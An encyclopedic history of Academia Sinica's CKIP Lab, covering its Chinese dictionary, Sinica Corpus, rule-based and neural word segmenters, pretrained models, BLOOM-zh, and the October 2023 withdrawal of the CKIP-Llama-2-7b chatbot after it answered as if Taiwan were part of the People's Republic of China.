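# Academia Sinica's CKIP Lab and Traditional Chinese language technology, from dictionaries to large language models

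## The founding of CKIP, its corpora and its rule-based word segmentation, 1986 to 2018

CKIP (Chinese Knowledge and Information Processing) is a research group at Academia Sinica in Taipei that has built dictionaries, corpora and text-processing software for Chinese since 1986. Academia Sinica is Taiwan's national academy and highest-ranking research institution, and reports directly to the Office of the President. The group's main products are a program that divides Chinese text into words and the Sinica Corpus, a collection of Mandarin texts in which every word has a grammatical label. In October 2023, CKIP withdrew a chatbot, CKIP-Llama-2-7b, after it answered as if Taiwan were part of the People's Republic of China.

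Taiwan and Hong Kong write Chinese in Traditional characters, while mainland China uses Simplified characters, many of which have fewer strokes (語 becomes 语, 體 becomes 体). Vocabulary also differs. The word for software is 軟體 in Taiwan and 软件 on the mainland, so converting the characters one by one does not turn a mainland text into a Taiwanese one.

Chinese is written without spaces between words. Many words have two or more characters, but almost any character can also be a word by itself. Before a program can parse or translate a sentence, it has to choose where to divide it into words, a task called word segmentation. Chen and Bai (1998), in *Unknown Word Detection for Chinese by a Corpus-based Learning Method*, give the example of 台灣大學生, which can be divided in several ways. 台灣/大學生 means "university student in Taiwan", 台灣大學/生 means "National Taiwan University / give birth to", and 台灣/大學/生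 is also possible.

CKIP's later work is based on language models, programs trained on text to predict missing or following words, which can then analyse or generate text. A language model reads text as tokens, each of which may be a character, a word or part of a word. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns general patterns from a great deal of text. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller set of examples to make the model follow instructions or do a particular task.

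### Two institutes and a shared purpose

CKIP Lab dates its founding to 1986, when the Institute of Information Science and the Institute of Linguistics formed a joint team. The team's purpose was to build reusable dictionaries, corpora and processing tools that research institutes in Taiwan and abroad could share.

Keh-Jiann Chen, of the Institute of Information Science, worked on the computing side and co-wrote the group's main papers on segmentation. Academia Sinica's *中文詞知識庫*, a technology-licensing notice, names Chen and Wei-Yun Ma, who later headed the group, as the dictionary's creators. Chu-Ren Huang, a linguist with a 1987 doctorate from Cornell, co-led CKIP and directed or co-directed the dictionary, the Sinica Corpus and the Sinica Treebank, according to *Chu-Ren Huang 黃居仁(computational linguistics)*, a biography reposted on a blog. A 1996 paper on the corpus places Huang in the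 Institute of History and Philology, so the lab's account of 1986 probably uses a later name for the linguists' institute.

Chen and Huang also sat on the programme committee of Taiwan's first conference on computational linguistics, in 1988. That committee started the Association for Computational Linguistics and Chinese Language Processing (ACLCLP), which was formally established in 1990 and distributes CKIP's resources.

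### The dictionary and the Sinica Corpus

CKIP's other work builds on its dictionary, or lexicon, which had about 90,000 entries in 1992. The edition that ACLCLP licenses has about 80,000, each with its written form, frequency in a five-million-word corpus, grammatical category and pronunciation. About 45,000 nouns also have semantic features. Besides ordinary words, the dictionary lists idioms, common proper names and some classical vocabulary. When the compilers doubted whether a string was a word or a compound, their policy was to include it. A larger dictionary allows more ways to divide a sentence into words, but CKIP had rules for choosing among them.

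The Sinica Corpus was the first balanced corpus of Chinese with part-of-speech tags. "Balanced" means that the compilers chose texts in fixed proportions to represent the language as a whole, not just one source such as newspapers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (1996), in *SINICA CORPUS*, classified every text by genre, style, mode, topic and medium, whereas the older Brown corpus of American English controlled only for topic. For example, a children's story from a schoolbook has the genre "prose", the style "description", the mode "written", the topic "children's literature" and the medium "textbook". Topic remained the main control, with targets of 35% social sciences, 20% literature, 20% general and leisure, 10% each for philosophy and natural sciences, and 5% arts.

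According to CKIP Lab's *Sinica Corpus*, a small trial edition of the corpus opened to academics in 1994, version 3.0 followed in 1997 with five million words, and version 4.0 was ready for licensing in 2010. The version 4.0 search page opened to the public in 2013. ACLCLP's *中央研究院漢語平衡語料庫 簡介*, a short guide to version 4.0, counts 11,245,932 words in 19,247 texts, all from between 1981 and 2007. By then the balance of topics had shifted, with 39% of texts on society, 28% on everyday life, and literature down to 13%. These shares may not match the proportions in words.

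To divide the texts into words, the compilers followed a draft standard from Taiwan's computational linguistics society, which defines a segmentation unit as the smallest string with an independent meaning and a fixed grammatical category. A string whose meaning does not follow from its parts counts as one unit, so 東西, literally "east-west" but meaning "thing", is one word. Later guidelines are less strict. For example, strings that occur very often should be units "when possible". Work on the corpus and the standard took place at the same time, and the corpus supplied hard cases for the standard.

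Chen and colleagues first tagged a small part of the corpus with a mixture of rules and statistics and corrected it by hand. That part became training data for a statistical tagger, which chooses the most probable sequence of tags P for a sentence W by maximising Pr(P) × Pr(W|P). The tagger approximates Pr(P) as the product of the probabilities of each tag given the previous tag, and calculates Pr(W|P) as the product of the probabilities of each word given its tag. It needs context because the same word can have different tags. In a search of the corpus, 把 was a preposition 2,704 times and a measure word 211 times, with a handful of other uses. Human editors then corrected the tagger's output and compared all occurrences of words with several tags to find inconsistencies. The corpus uses 46 tags, reduced from the 178 categories in CKIP's lexicon.

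### Parsed sentences and word meanings

CKIP Lab's *Sinica Treebank* describes a treebank that the group built in 1997 from texts in the corpus. A treebank records the grammatical structure of each sentence as a tree. A program parsed the sentences and people checked the results. Version 3.0 has 61,087 trees covering 361,834 words, or about six words a tree.

E-HowNet, the fourth resource, is a network of word meanings. It extends HowNet, which Dong Zhendong founded around 1988, and connects more than 90,000 entries from CKIP's dictionary to it. In *Chinese Language Understanding and Knowledge Graph*, Ma (2018) shows that each definition combines basic concepts with named relations between them. For example, a hospital is a place in the medical domain for treating disease, and a patient is a human who is ill or being treated. Synonyms have the same definition, and near-synonyms differ in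 one part of it: 病危 is "ill" with the manner "serious", while 久病 is "ill" with a long duration. A program can therefore compare two words by comparing their definitions, and it can follow links from "hospital" to "disease" even if it has never seen the two together in a text.

Researchers also combined these hand-made definitions with meanings learned from text. According to Academia Sinica's *Natural Language and Knowledge Processing Laboratory*, one such system predicted how positive or negative a word is and won first prize for that measure at an international contest in 2016.

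None of the four resources was open in the way open-source software is. Under ACLCLP's *平衡語料庫授權使用協議書*, the licence for the Sinica Corpus, authors keep the copyright in their texts and users may use the corpus only for non-profit research. They may not redistribute it or put it, or word lists and frequency counts taken directly from it, into a commercial product. ACLCLP charges an individual US$200 and a non-profit institution with two to ten users US$1,000. The dictionary costs ACLCLP licensees US$500 for up to ten users. A thousand of the treebank's trees are free online. A sample of E-HowNet is available from Taiwan's National Center for High-performance Computing, but NCHC's *TE_01_廣義知網中文詞知識庫_抽樣資料* notes that the center's permission to distribute the full set had expired by September 2022. In practice, CKIP shared its work with researchers, while companies had to negotiate separately.

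### Choosing between readings

The segmenter begins with dictionary lookup. It scans a sentence from the left and finds every dictionary word that could start at the current character. The simplest way to choose among them is greedy longest match, which always takes the longest. In 研究生命起源, "to study the origin of life", the longest word at the start is 研究生, "graduate student", so greedy matching produces 研究生/命/起源, "graduate student / life / origin".

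In 1992 Chen and Liu, in *Word Identification for Mandarin Chinese Sentences*, published a method that looks further ahead. Whenever more than one word fits, the program forms the possible sequences of three words from that point and compares them. It applies six rules in order, moving to the next only if the sequences are still tied:

1. Take the sequence that covers the most characters.
2. Take the sequence whose word lengths vary least.
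3. Take the sequence with the fewest bound morphemes, which are characters that cannot stand alone as words.
4. Take the sequence with the fewest characters inside number-and-measure expressions.
5. Take the sequence whose single-character words are very common ones, such as prepositions and conjunctions.
6. Take the most probable sequence, estimated from word frequencies or from how often words follow one another.

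The program keeps only the first word of the winning sequence, then starts again at the next character.

In the example, 研究/生命/起源 and 研究生/命/起源 both cover all six characters, so rule 1 gives a tie. Under rule 2, the first sequence has word lengths 2, 2 and 2, and the second has 3, 1 and 2. Both have a mean of 2. The first has a variance of 0, while the second has squared deviations of 1, 1 and 0, which sum to 2 and give a variance of 2/3. (Chen and Liu skip the division by three and compare 0 with 2, which gives the same ranking.) The program selects 研究 and correctly segments the sentence as "study / life / origin".

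This example illustrates rule 2 well, but it is not typical. Rule 1 settled 93.21% of the ambiguities in Chen and Liu's test and was right 99.69% of the time, while rules 2, 3 and 4 together settled 1.71%. A characteristic error of rule 2 occurs in 在下三週, "in the next three weeks". The right division is 在/下三週, one character and then three, but rule 2 produces the even split 在下/三週 because 在下 is also an old-fashioned word for "I". Rule 6, the last resort, was wrong in 51 of 157 cases.

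Tsai (1996), in *MMSEG*, compared greedy matching with three-word lookahead on a sample of 1,013 words, using a separate dictionary and a modified set of rules. Greedy matching produced 46 wrong words and three-word matching produced 16. Tsai's program also brought the 1992 rules into use outside the laboratory. Another programmer built its algorithms into a code library called libtabe, and XCIN, a widely used tool for typing Chinese on Unix-like systems, used that library to turn phonetic input into characters.

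Some patterns produce too many words to list in a dictionary, such as determiners and numbers with a measure word, as in 這三本, "these three" (of books). Chen and Liu covered almost all of these with 76 rules, which the program matches at the same time as the dictionary, as if every such expression had an entry. The program handles reduplicated words in a later step, because it must find the words before it can detect that one repeats. In 跳跳舞, "dance a little", the first character of the verb 跳舞 appears twice. Twelve rules handle verbs of this kind, and three handle repeated measure expressions. Five more cover questions such as 放不放心, "stop worrying or not?", which repeat part of a verb around the negative 不.

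On 2,801 sentences with 17,494 words, the system identified 99.66% of the words, and 99.77% of the words in its output were correct. These figures exclude errors from proper names and from words formed with prefixes and suffixes. Chen and Liu had postponed affixed words to the parsing stage and had no workable method for names.

### Words missing from the dictionary

CKIP's lexicon lacked many names and new compounds. In *Unknown Word Extraction for Chinese Documents* (2002), Chen and Ma reported that 3.51% of the words in the Sinica Corpus were not in the lexicon. In three million words of the corpus, Chen and Bai counted 34,372 missing common nouns and 14,813 missing proper nouns, so most of the missing words were not names.

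When a word is missing from the dictionary, lookup splits it into smaller pieces, which can help detect it. The name 王英雄 (Wang Ying-Xiong), for example, becomes 王/英雄, "king / hero". In one set of test data, 4,572 of 4,632 missing words left at least one single character when split. But a single character is not a reliable sign of a missing word, because it is usually a word itself. Of the 69,733 single characters in the test data, only 9,343 belonged to a missing word.

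Chen and Bai therefore had a program learn the contexts in which a single character is a proper word. One such context is an adverb of degree before a verb that describes a state. Any character that fits none of the learned patterns is flagged as a possible piece of a missing word. The system that Chen and Ma described started from 1,455,633 candidate patterns and kept 45,839 after removing the rare, unreliable and redundant ones. It flagged at least one piece of 96% of the missing words, and 60% of its flags were correct.

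The next step joins the suspect pieces to their neighbours. For personal names, the program looks for one of about a hundred common surnames followed by one or two more characters. It can be unclear where the name ends. For example, 張明正要殺人 could mean "Zhang Ming-Zheng wants to kill somebody" or "Zhang Ming just wants to kill somebody". If 張明來了, "Zhang Ming has come", appears elsewhere in the document, the program chooses the shorter name. Twelve statistical rules handle words of no particular type. One of them joins two pieces if they occur together at least twice in the document and each predicts the other with a probability of at least 0.8.

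A final check removes candidates that do not fit the surrounding grammar. When candidates overlap, it keeps the one with the highest score, calculated as frequency times length in characters. In 律師班乃特說, "the lawyer Bennett said", the program could extract either 班乃特 (Bennett) or 律師班 ("lawyer class"). Both are three characters long, but 班乃特 occurred five times in that document and 律師班 only twice, so the program keeps 班乃特, with a score of 15 against 6.

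On 100 documents with 1,160 different missing words, the method extracted 890 candidates, of which 791 were correct, giving a precision of 89% and a recall of 68%. *A Bottom-up Merging Algorithm for Chinese Unknown Word Extraction* (Ma and Chen, 2003) presented further work on extraction the next year.

Part-of-speech tagging happens both before and after this process. Many of the detection patterns refer to grammatical classes, so the text must first be tagged. For the newly found words, Chen and Ma predicted tags from the characters in each word, with about 80% accuracy. CKIP Lab's *Word Segmentation* describes the finished system as having a 100,000-entry lexicon and tagging both known and unknown words.

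### The 2003 segmentation contest

Until 2003, laboratories mostly tested segmenters on their own texts and standards, as CKIP had done in 1992. In spring 2003, SIGHAN, the Chinese-language interest group of the Association for Computational Linguistics, organised a common test. *The First International Chinese Word Segmentation Bakeoff* (Sproat and Emerson, 2003) reports the results for twelve participating sites.

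The contest used four corpora, each with its own segmentation standard. The Academia Sinica and City University of Hong Kong corpora used Traditional characters, and the Beijing University and University of Pennsylvania corpora used Simplified. In the closed track, participants could use only the training text for the corpus being tested, while in the open track they could add dictionaries and any other resources. Participants could not enter the test on their own institution's corpus, so CKIP could not enter the Academia Sinica test. It entered the Hong Kong and Beijing tests.

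The table gives F scores, which combine precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. Simple longest matching using words from the training text scored 0.867 on both corpora.

| Track | Entrants | CKIP's score | CKIP's place | Best other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, closed | 4 | 0.940 | 1st | 0.924 |
| Hong Kong, open | 3 | 0.956 | 1st | 0.886 |
| Beijing, closed | 8 | 0.936 | 6th | 0.951 |
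| Beijing, open | 6 | 0.938 | 3rd | 0.959 |

CKIP Lab summarises this as first place for Traditional Chinese, which is fair for the Hong Kong corpus. CKIP won the open track there by a wide margin. It also recovered 78.8% of the words that did not occur in the training text, against 61.6% for the next best entrant on that measure, which suggests that its dictionary and its work on missing words helped. In the closed track, which did not allow outside dictionaries, the University of Pennsylvania's system recovered more of those words than CKIP's (67.0% against 62.5%) but scored lower overall.

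But CKIP had only three rivals in one track and two in the other, and no contest result compares it with other systems on the second Traditional corpus. It finished in the middle of a larger field on Beijing's Simplified text. Sproat and Emerson concluded that there was "clearly no single best system". They also warned that systems built mainly on dictionaries and grammar could be at a disadvantage against systems trained only on the contest data, because each corpus followed its own definition of a word. On Academia Sinica's corpus, for example, both outside systems in the open track scored below simple longest matching, perhaps because their extra resources followed other standards.

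Even CKIP's best score was well below the 99.77% of 1992. The contest included names and other unfamiliar words in the scoring, and it used a standard other than CKIP's own.

By May 2018 Ma headed the group. Ma's slides from that month list deep learning first among the group's five research areas, but its public services still included the segmenter, the parser and E-HowNet. CKIP's neural segmenter followed in 2019.

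## CKIP's neural tools and pretrained models, 2019 to early 2023

CkipTagger, which CKIP Lab released in August 2019, divides text into words with a neural network instead of a dictionary and rules. It treats segmentation as a labelling task. The network reads the characters of a sentence and labels each one B if it begins a word or I if it continues one. Peng-Hsuan Li, who wrote the program, gave the example 今天天氣真好, "the weather is really nice today", in the slides *CkipTagger* (2019):

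| Character | 今 | 天 | 天 | 氣 | 真 | 好 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | B | I | B | I | B | B |

Cutting the sentence before every B gives 今天/天氣/真/好, "today / weather / really / good". The character 天 occurs twice and needs a different label each time. The second and third characters could also form 天天, "every day", so the network has to use the surrounding characters to choose the labels. It learns this from sentences that people have divided into words.

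Statistical segmenters used similar labels before neural networks became common. The approach does not need a dictionary, so it helps with words a dictionary lacks. CKIP's older program split an unlisted name such as 王英雄 into pieces and then had to rejoin them. A neural network can label the name's three characters B, I, I in one step.

### CkipTagger

CkipTagger uses a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network). One half reads the sentence from left to right and the other from right to left, each carrying forward a summary of the text so far. At each character, the program combines the two summaries to choose a label. A second network assigns parts of speech, and a third finds and classifies names, dates, amounts and similar expressions (named entity recognition).

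Li trained the segmenter and the part-of-speech tagger on the Sinica Corpus, and the entity recogniser on the Chinese part of OntoNotes 5.0, a labelled collection of texts. The program represents each of 13,136 characters as a list of 300 numbers learned from about 1.56 billion characters of Central News Agency reports and Chinese Wikipedia.

CkipTagger had a word segmentation F score of 97.33% on 50,000 sentences held back from the Sinica Corpus. CKIP's older segmenter scored 95.91%, and Jieba, a popular open-source segmenter, scored 89.80% with a Traditional Chinese dictionary. CkipTagger got both the boundaries and the part of speech right for 94.59% of words, compared with 90.62% for the older program. Jieba probably scored lower partly because it defines words differently, having been trained on Simplified Chinese text from other sources.

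*Multifaceted Assessments of Traditional Chinese Word Segmentation Tool on Large Corpora* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) compared CkipTagger with Jieba and MONPA, which three of the paper's four authors had helped to build. The tools were tested on data from the SIGHAN contests without retraining. On the 2003 Academia Sinica data, CkipTagger scored 98.22%, MONPA 94.24% and Jieba 76.52%. On the Hong Kong data, the scores were 91.50%, 89.10% and 72.85%. CkipTagger's Academia Sinica score may be inflated, because the contest text could overlap with its training data. Its Hong Kong score is below the 95.6% that CKIP's older system achieved in the 2003 open track, but that system could use the contest's Hong Kong training text.

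MONPA was better at recognising entities in 30 Taiwanese news reports, scoring 88.28% against 79.38%. Jieba was the fastest of the three tools. In Li's test, CkipTagger segmented about 39,000 characters of news a second on a graphics card, but Yeh and colleagues found it much slower than Jieba on large collections.

Users can still give CkipTagger a word list, which it treats as either suggestions or requirements. In Li's test, a specialised dictionary raised the F score from 97.32% to 97.50% when its words were suggestions, but lowered it to 97.03% when they were requirements.

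Li released CkipTagger under the GNU General Public License 3.0. Anyone may use and modify it, including commercially, but those who distribute a modified version must provide its source code under the same or a similar licence. This was a large change from the Sinica Corpus, which remained restricted to non-profit research.

### What a two-way network cannot represent

A bidirectional LSTM summarises the text before and after a word separately. Li, Fu and Ma (2019) proved in *Why Attention?* that this prevents it from learning some patterns. The paper, presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2020, illustrates this with four English phrases. "Key and Peele" is the title of a television show and "You and I" of a song, while "Key and I" and "You and Peele" are not titles. A program that marks titles should therefore label "and" as inside a title in the first two phrases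 and outside one in the other two.

To choose a label for "and", the network adds a score from the left context, a score from the right context and a constant. Let L and R be the amounts by which each side favours "inside" over "outside", and let b be the constant difference. Correct labels require:

- Key and Peele: L(Key) + R(Peele) + b > 0
- You and I: L(You) + R(I) + b > 0
- Key and I: L(Key) + R(I) + b < 0
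- You and Peele: L(You) + R(Peele) + b < 0

Adding the first two lines gives L(Key) + L(You) + R(Peele) + R(I) + 2b > 0. Adding the last two gives the same sum, but less than 0. Both cannot be true, so the network can label at most three of the four correctly. More layers do not help if each direction still reads only its own side. Scoring how likely one label is to follow another, a common addition, does not remove the problem either, because those scores do not depend on the words.

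The paper gives two remedies, crossed layers and attention. With crossed layers, the second layer in each direction reads the first layer's output from both directions. With attention, the network compares each word with all the others and takes more information from the best matches. The comparison multiplies features of the two words together, so the effect of "Key" can depend on whether "Peele" or "I" follows. Li's slides show crossed layers in CkipTagger's part-of-speech network.

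Li and colleagues tested both remedies on English named entities. On OntoNotes, the F score rose from 87.75% to 88.27% with crossed layers and 88.40% with attention. On WNUT 2017, a smaller and noisier dataset, it rose from 40.68% to 42.85% with crossed layers and 42.26% with attention. These gains are modest but consistent with the proof. On OntoNotes, attention added only 0.1 points for one-word names but 2.3 points for three-word names.

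### CKIP Transformers

In December 2020 CKIP released CKIP Transformers, a set of pretrained language models with tools for the same three tasks. A transformer is a network that uses attention in every layer. The package has BERT, ALBERT and GPT-2 models. ALBERT is a smaller variant of BERT that reuses the same parameters in several layers.

BERT and ALBERT learn by filling in masked characters. In the usual procedure, the training program selects 15% of the tokens, replaces 80% of these with a mask marker and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model then predicts the originals. GPT-2 learns to predict the next token, so it can generate new text one token at a time. If the fourth character of 今天天氣真好 is missing, BERT can use both 今天天 and 真好 to predict 氣, while GPT-2 can use only 今天天. BERT is better suited to labelling, where the right answer often depends on what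 comes next. In 研究生命起源, for example, whether 生 belongs to 研究生 or 生命 depends on the characters that follow it.

CKIP trained the language models on 1.22 billion characters of Central News Agency reports and 0.50 billion characters of Chinese Wikipedia. It then fine-tuned the BERT and ALBERT models for entity recognition on OntoNotes, and for segmentation and part-of-speech tagging on the Sinica Corpus, so the tools still depended on that hand-labelled corpus from the 1990s and 2000s.

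Users of CKIP's models load the existing 21,128-entry vocabulary from bert-base-chinese, Google's Chinese BERT model. This vocabulary splits Chinese text into single characters, so the language models do not need a segmenter to prepare their input.

CKIP tested the models itself, on parts of the same corpora that it had kept out of training. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. BERT's figures are not comparable with GPT-2's, because BERT uses the text on both sides of the token it predicts.

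| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Segmentation (F score) | Part of speech (accuracy) | Named entities (F score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT tiny | 4 million | 4.80 | 96.66% | 94.48% | 71.17% |
| ALBERT base | 11 million | 2.65 | 97.33% | 95.30% | 79.47% |
| BERT tiny | 12 million | 8.07 | 96.98% | 95.11% | 74.21% |
| BERT base | 102 million | 1.88 | 97.60% | 95.67% | 81.18% |
| GPT-2 tiny | 4 million | 16.94 | – | – | – |
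| GPT-2 base | 102 million | 8.36 | – | – | – |

ALBERT tiny has about 4% as many parameters as BERT base and scores less than one point lower in segmentation, but ten points lower in entity recognition. On the same text, CKIP's BERT base had a perplexity of 1.88, compared with 2.53 for Google's model.

CKIP's table does not include speed. An early release ranked ALBERT tiny, ALBERT base and BERT base as levels 1, 2 and 3. *Chinese Word Segmentation*, a set of university course notes, describes level 1 as the fastest and level 3 as the most accurate.

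The improvement over CkipTagger was small. When CKIP retrained BERT base on CkipTagger's data, the model's F score for segmentation was 97.84%, compared with CkipTagger's 97.33%. For segmentation and tagging together it was 94.91%, compared with 94.75%, and for entity recognition it was 79.20%, compared with 77.87%.

Academia Sinica's *Transformer 架構下的增強型中文語言模型與任務套件(CKIP Transformers)* (2022) suggests using the package for chatbots, customer service and the analysis of public opinion. Its count of 61 word classes includes labels for punctuation and spaces. The 18 entity types are 11 kinds of name (people, groups, facilities, organisations, geopolitical areas, other locations, products, events, works of art, laws and languages) and 7 kinds of quantity (dates, times, percentages, money, measurements, ordinal numbers and cardinal numbers). The tools make plain mistakes even in CKIP's own sample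 output, labelling 今天 ("today") as a location and 勞工部長 ("labour minister") as an organisation. CKIP Transformers has the same licence as CkipTagger.

### HanTrans and older Chinese

Models trained on modern news and Wikipedia are poorly suited to classical texts. In *HanTrans*, Lin and Ma (2022) trained models on four Academia Sinica corpora: Old Chinese (up to the Western Han dynasty), Middle Chinese (from the Eastern Han to the Northern and Southern dynasties), early modern Chinese (from the Tang onwards) and the modern Sinica Corpus. They first had to extend the borrowed vocabulary. CKIP's BERT base did not recognise four of the characters in one classical sentence, and the extended vocabulary covered three of them.

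Lin and Ma trained one model on each era and another on all four, then tested every model on every era. On Old Chinese, perplexity fell from 233.64 for CKIP's existing BERT base to 24.76 for the model trained on that era and 31.18 for the combined model. The F scores for segmentation, in per cent, were:

| Training text | Old | Middle | Early modern | Modern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKIP's existing segmenter | 86.57 | 82.91 | 84.32 | 98.13 |
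| Old | 97.61 | 88.57 | 83.29 | 70.38 |
| Middle | 92.64 | 92.65 | 89.48 | 78.38 |
| Early modern | 90.87 | 92.19 | 94.65 | 81.21 |
| Modern | 87.02 | 83.58 | 84.94 | 96.94 |
| All four | 97.45 | 92.00 | 94.10 | 96.73 |

The model trained on early modern Chinese did almost as well on Middle Chinese as the model trained for it, so some of what a segmenter learns carries over between neighbouring eras. Lin and Ma reported the same effect in the language models, but they misread their figures, calling a perplexity of 77.41 better than 70.62 when lower is better. Training on all the eras together did not improve segmentation over training on the right one, but it lets users segment a text without knowing when it was written, and scores drop by less than 0.7 points.

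Part-of-speech tagging did not transfer between corpora. The Old Chinese corpus has 428 word classes, 382 of which appear in no other corpus, so a tagger trained on it assigns many labels that cannot be correct in the others. Even the combined tagger scored only 42.44% on Middle Chinese, compared with 80.49% for the tagger trained on that era.

### Is segmentation still necessary?

A few months before CkipTagger came out, Meng, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Is Word Segmentation Necessary for Deep Learning of Chinese Representations?*, questioned whether Chinese text needs to be split into words for neural networks. They trained pairs of models, in which one took words as input and the other took characters, and compared them on four tasks.

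In translation from English to Chinese, a standard model scored 42.36 with characters and 39.69 with words on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The advantage of using characters was smaller from Chinese to English, where the scores were 34.77 and 33.94. Characters also gave better results in language modelling and in judging whether two sentences have the same meaning. The results for text classification were closer, and words scored 0.05 points higher on one set of news articles.

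Meng and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to rare words. When they segmented a standard corpus with Jieba, 48.7% of its 50,266 distinct words occurred only once, which gave a model little chance to learn them. Characters recur far more often. Segmentation errors can also carry over into the later task, and different corpora divide even a name such as 姚明 (Yao Ming) differently. They did not present their results as conclusive, and they mostly used Jieba on mainland text. A more accurate segmenter might have narrowed the gap, but many words would still have been rare.

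CKIP's own models support the objection in one respect. BERT base reads characters and does not require segmentation, though it can segment text after pre-training. The case for segmentation is now strongest where people or simpler programs need the words themselves. Yeh and colleagues gave segmented film reviews to a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. It scored 88.79% with CkipTagger's segmentation and 80.98% with Jieba's, but on hotel reviews the difference was only 0.17 points.

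Apps for language learners also use word segmentation. Pindu's *Where do Chinese words begin and end?* describes it as critical to the company's Chinese reading app, which has included Jieba since its launch. Linguists need word boundaries to count words and study their grammar, and researchers can also use word counts to examine what a language model writes. In *Extending the Pre-Training of BLOOM for Improved Support of Traditional Chinese*, Ennen, Hsu and colleagues (2023) used CkipTagger to look for social bias in a model's output. They removed very common words and listed the words that the model most often associated with each group.

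### BLOOM-zh

The model in that study, BLOOM-zh, was also CKIP researchers' first step towards large generative models. MediaTek Research, part of the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek, built it with Academia Sinica. Six of the paper's nine authors worked at MediaTek Research. Wei-Yun Ma, CKIP's head, was one of the two corresponding authors. The other two Academia Sinica authors, Chin-Tung Lin and Yin-Hsiang Liao, are listed as members on CKIP Lab's model page.

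Ennen and colleagues built on BLOOM, a family of multilingual models that the BigScience project had released in 2022 for anyone to download. BLOOM's training data contained about 341 billion tokens, of which only about 150 million were Traditional Chinese, nearly all from Wikipedia. They applied continued pre-training, meaning further training on new text, to two of the smaller models, with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They began with BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

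The new dataset had 5.2 billion tokens, but training repeated much of the text, so the smaller model was trained on 11.5 billion tokens in total and the larger on 13 billion. Counting repeats, web pages made up 28.9% of the training text, books from the National Academy for Educational Research 20%, and Central News Agency reports 19.4%. The rest was mainly Wikipedia, thesis abstracts and instructions, which the team had converted from mostly Simplified Chinese. The Sinica Corpus, which had taken decades to build, supplied 0.4%.

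BLOOM-zh predicted Traditional Chinese better than its predecessors. On books kept out of training, the 3-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 28.39, compared with 35.80 for BLOOM and 51.72 for BLOOMZ. It also wrote in Traditional characters, whereas the older models often used Simplified ones.

The evidence that BLOOM-zh knew more about Taiwan is weaker. On a new test of 64 questions about Taiwanese people, food, places and history, the larger BLOOM-zh answered 25% correctly and BLOOM 23.44%, a difference of one question. The smaller BLOOM-zh improved by three questions. On DRCD, a test of reading comprehension in Traditional Chinese, the larger model scored 73.03%, against 81.51% for BLOOMZ, perhaps because the new training weakened BLOOMZ's ability to follow instructions. It also lost some ability in English, scoring 47.93% on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, against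 49.41% for BLOOMZ and 52.03% for BLOOM.

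## The release and withdrawal of CKIP-Llama-2-7b, October 2023 to June 2024

CKIP followed BLOOM-zh with CKIP-Llama-2-7b, a chatbot for Traditional Chinese with about 7 billion parameters. It released the code on 7 October 2023 and opened a web page where anyone could try the model. Users soon posted answers in which the chatbot gave the national day, anthem and leader of the People's Republic of China. Academia Sinica closed the page on 9 October, the day before Taiwan's national day, and issued statements on 9 and 10 October. Legislators questioned the institution about the model on 12 October. On 1 November Academia Sinica formed a working group to examine the incident, and its inquiry report followed in June 2024.

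### How CKIP built the model

CKIP started from two open-weight models, whose trained parameters others can download and train further. One was Llama-2-7b, from the American company Meta. The other was Atom-7B, a Chinese adaptation of Llama-2-7b by the company AtomEcho and an online group called the Llama Chinese Community.

Meta had trained Llama 2 mainly on English, so Atom-7B's developers continued its pre-training on a large amount of Chinese text. The model's description, Llama中文社区 and AtomEcho's *Atom-7B*, lists web text (including encyclopaedias, blogs, news, announcements and novels), Chinese Wikipedia, 200 gigabytes from the WuDao collection, and about 150 datasets from language-processing contests. The developers also extended the vocabulary to 65,000 entries, which made encoding and decoding Chinese about 350% faster.

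CKIP then added its own training text. Academia Sinica told reporters that the training material was mostly Traditional Chinese Wikipedia, abstracts of Taiwanese theses and data from the Chinese Open Instruction Generalist project (COIG) (Ting and Chung, 2023, *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up*). The inquiry report also lists the Sinica Corpus among the pre-training sources.

CKIP fine-tuned the model on two collections of instructions with model answers, COIG-PC and a Chinese version of dolly-15k. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) publishes COIG-PC. According to BAAI's dataset page, *COIG-PC*, the core of the collection is material that the company stardust.ai collected from the internet. Contributors from more than twenty universities then combined it with "almost all available Chinese datasets in the market", for a total of more than 3,000 tasks.

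Each COIG-PC record has an instruction, an input and an expected output. In BAAI's example, the instruction is to translate a sentence into English, the input is 我爱你 and the output is "I love you". Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make the expected output more probable given the instruction and input. The model can also pick up facts and vocabulary from the expected outputs.

Academia Sinica said the project aimed to improve Llama 2's handling of Traditional Chinese. One intended use was to generate analyses of historical figures and events from the Ming and Qing dynasties (1368 to 1912). Taiwanese media put the budget at NT$300,000 (about US$9,300), according to *Taiwan ‘self-developed’ AI language model says ‘the island belongs to China’* (2023), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

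### What the chatbot answered

The table combines answers from Ting and Chung's article and from Radio Free Asia's *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* (2023).

| Subject of the question | CKIP-Llama-2-7b's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| National day | 1 October | 10 October |
| National anthem | "March of the Volunteers" | The anthem of the Republic of China |
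| National leader | Xi Jinping | Tsai Ing-wen, then president |
| Constitution | That of the People's Republic of China | That of the Republic of China |
| The model's makers | A Fudan University laboratory and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | CKIP |

In its most detailed answer, about its makers, the chatbot also gave its nationality as Chinese, its residence as the Shanghai laboratory's servers and its birthday as 7 February 2023. Global Times took this answer from Taiwan's Central News Agency. Global Times reporters tried the same questions on the morning of 9 October and got no output.

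The reporters did get a reply when they asked which country "Taiwan island" belongs to. With the default settings, the answer was "China". They then lowered a setting called top-k to below 50, and the answer became "the People's Republic of China". The model picks each token at random from the k most probable ones, so a lower k excludes more of the unlikely tokens. This suggests that the mainland answer was not just an unlikely result of random sampling, although a few queries cannot show how often the model would have given it.

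### Ambiguity, hallucination and fine-tuning data

The inquiry report offers three explanations for the answers: ambiguous prompts, hallucination and the fine-tuning data.

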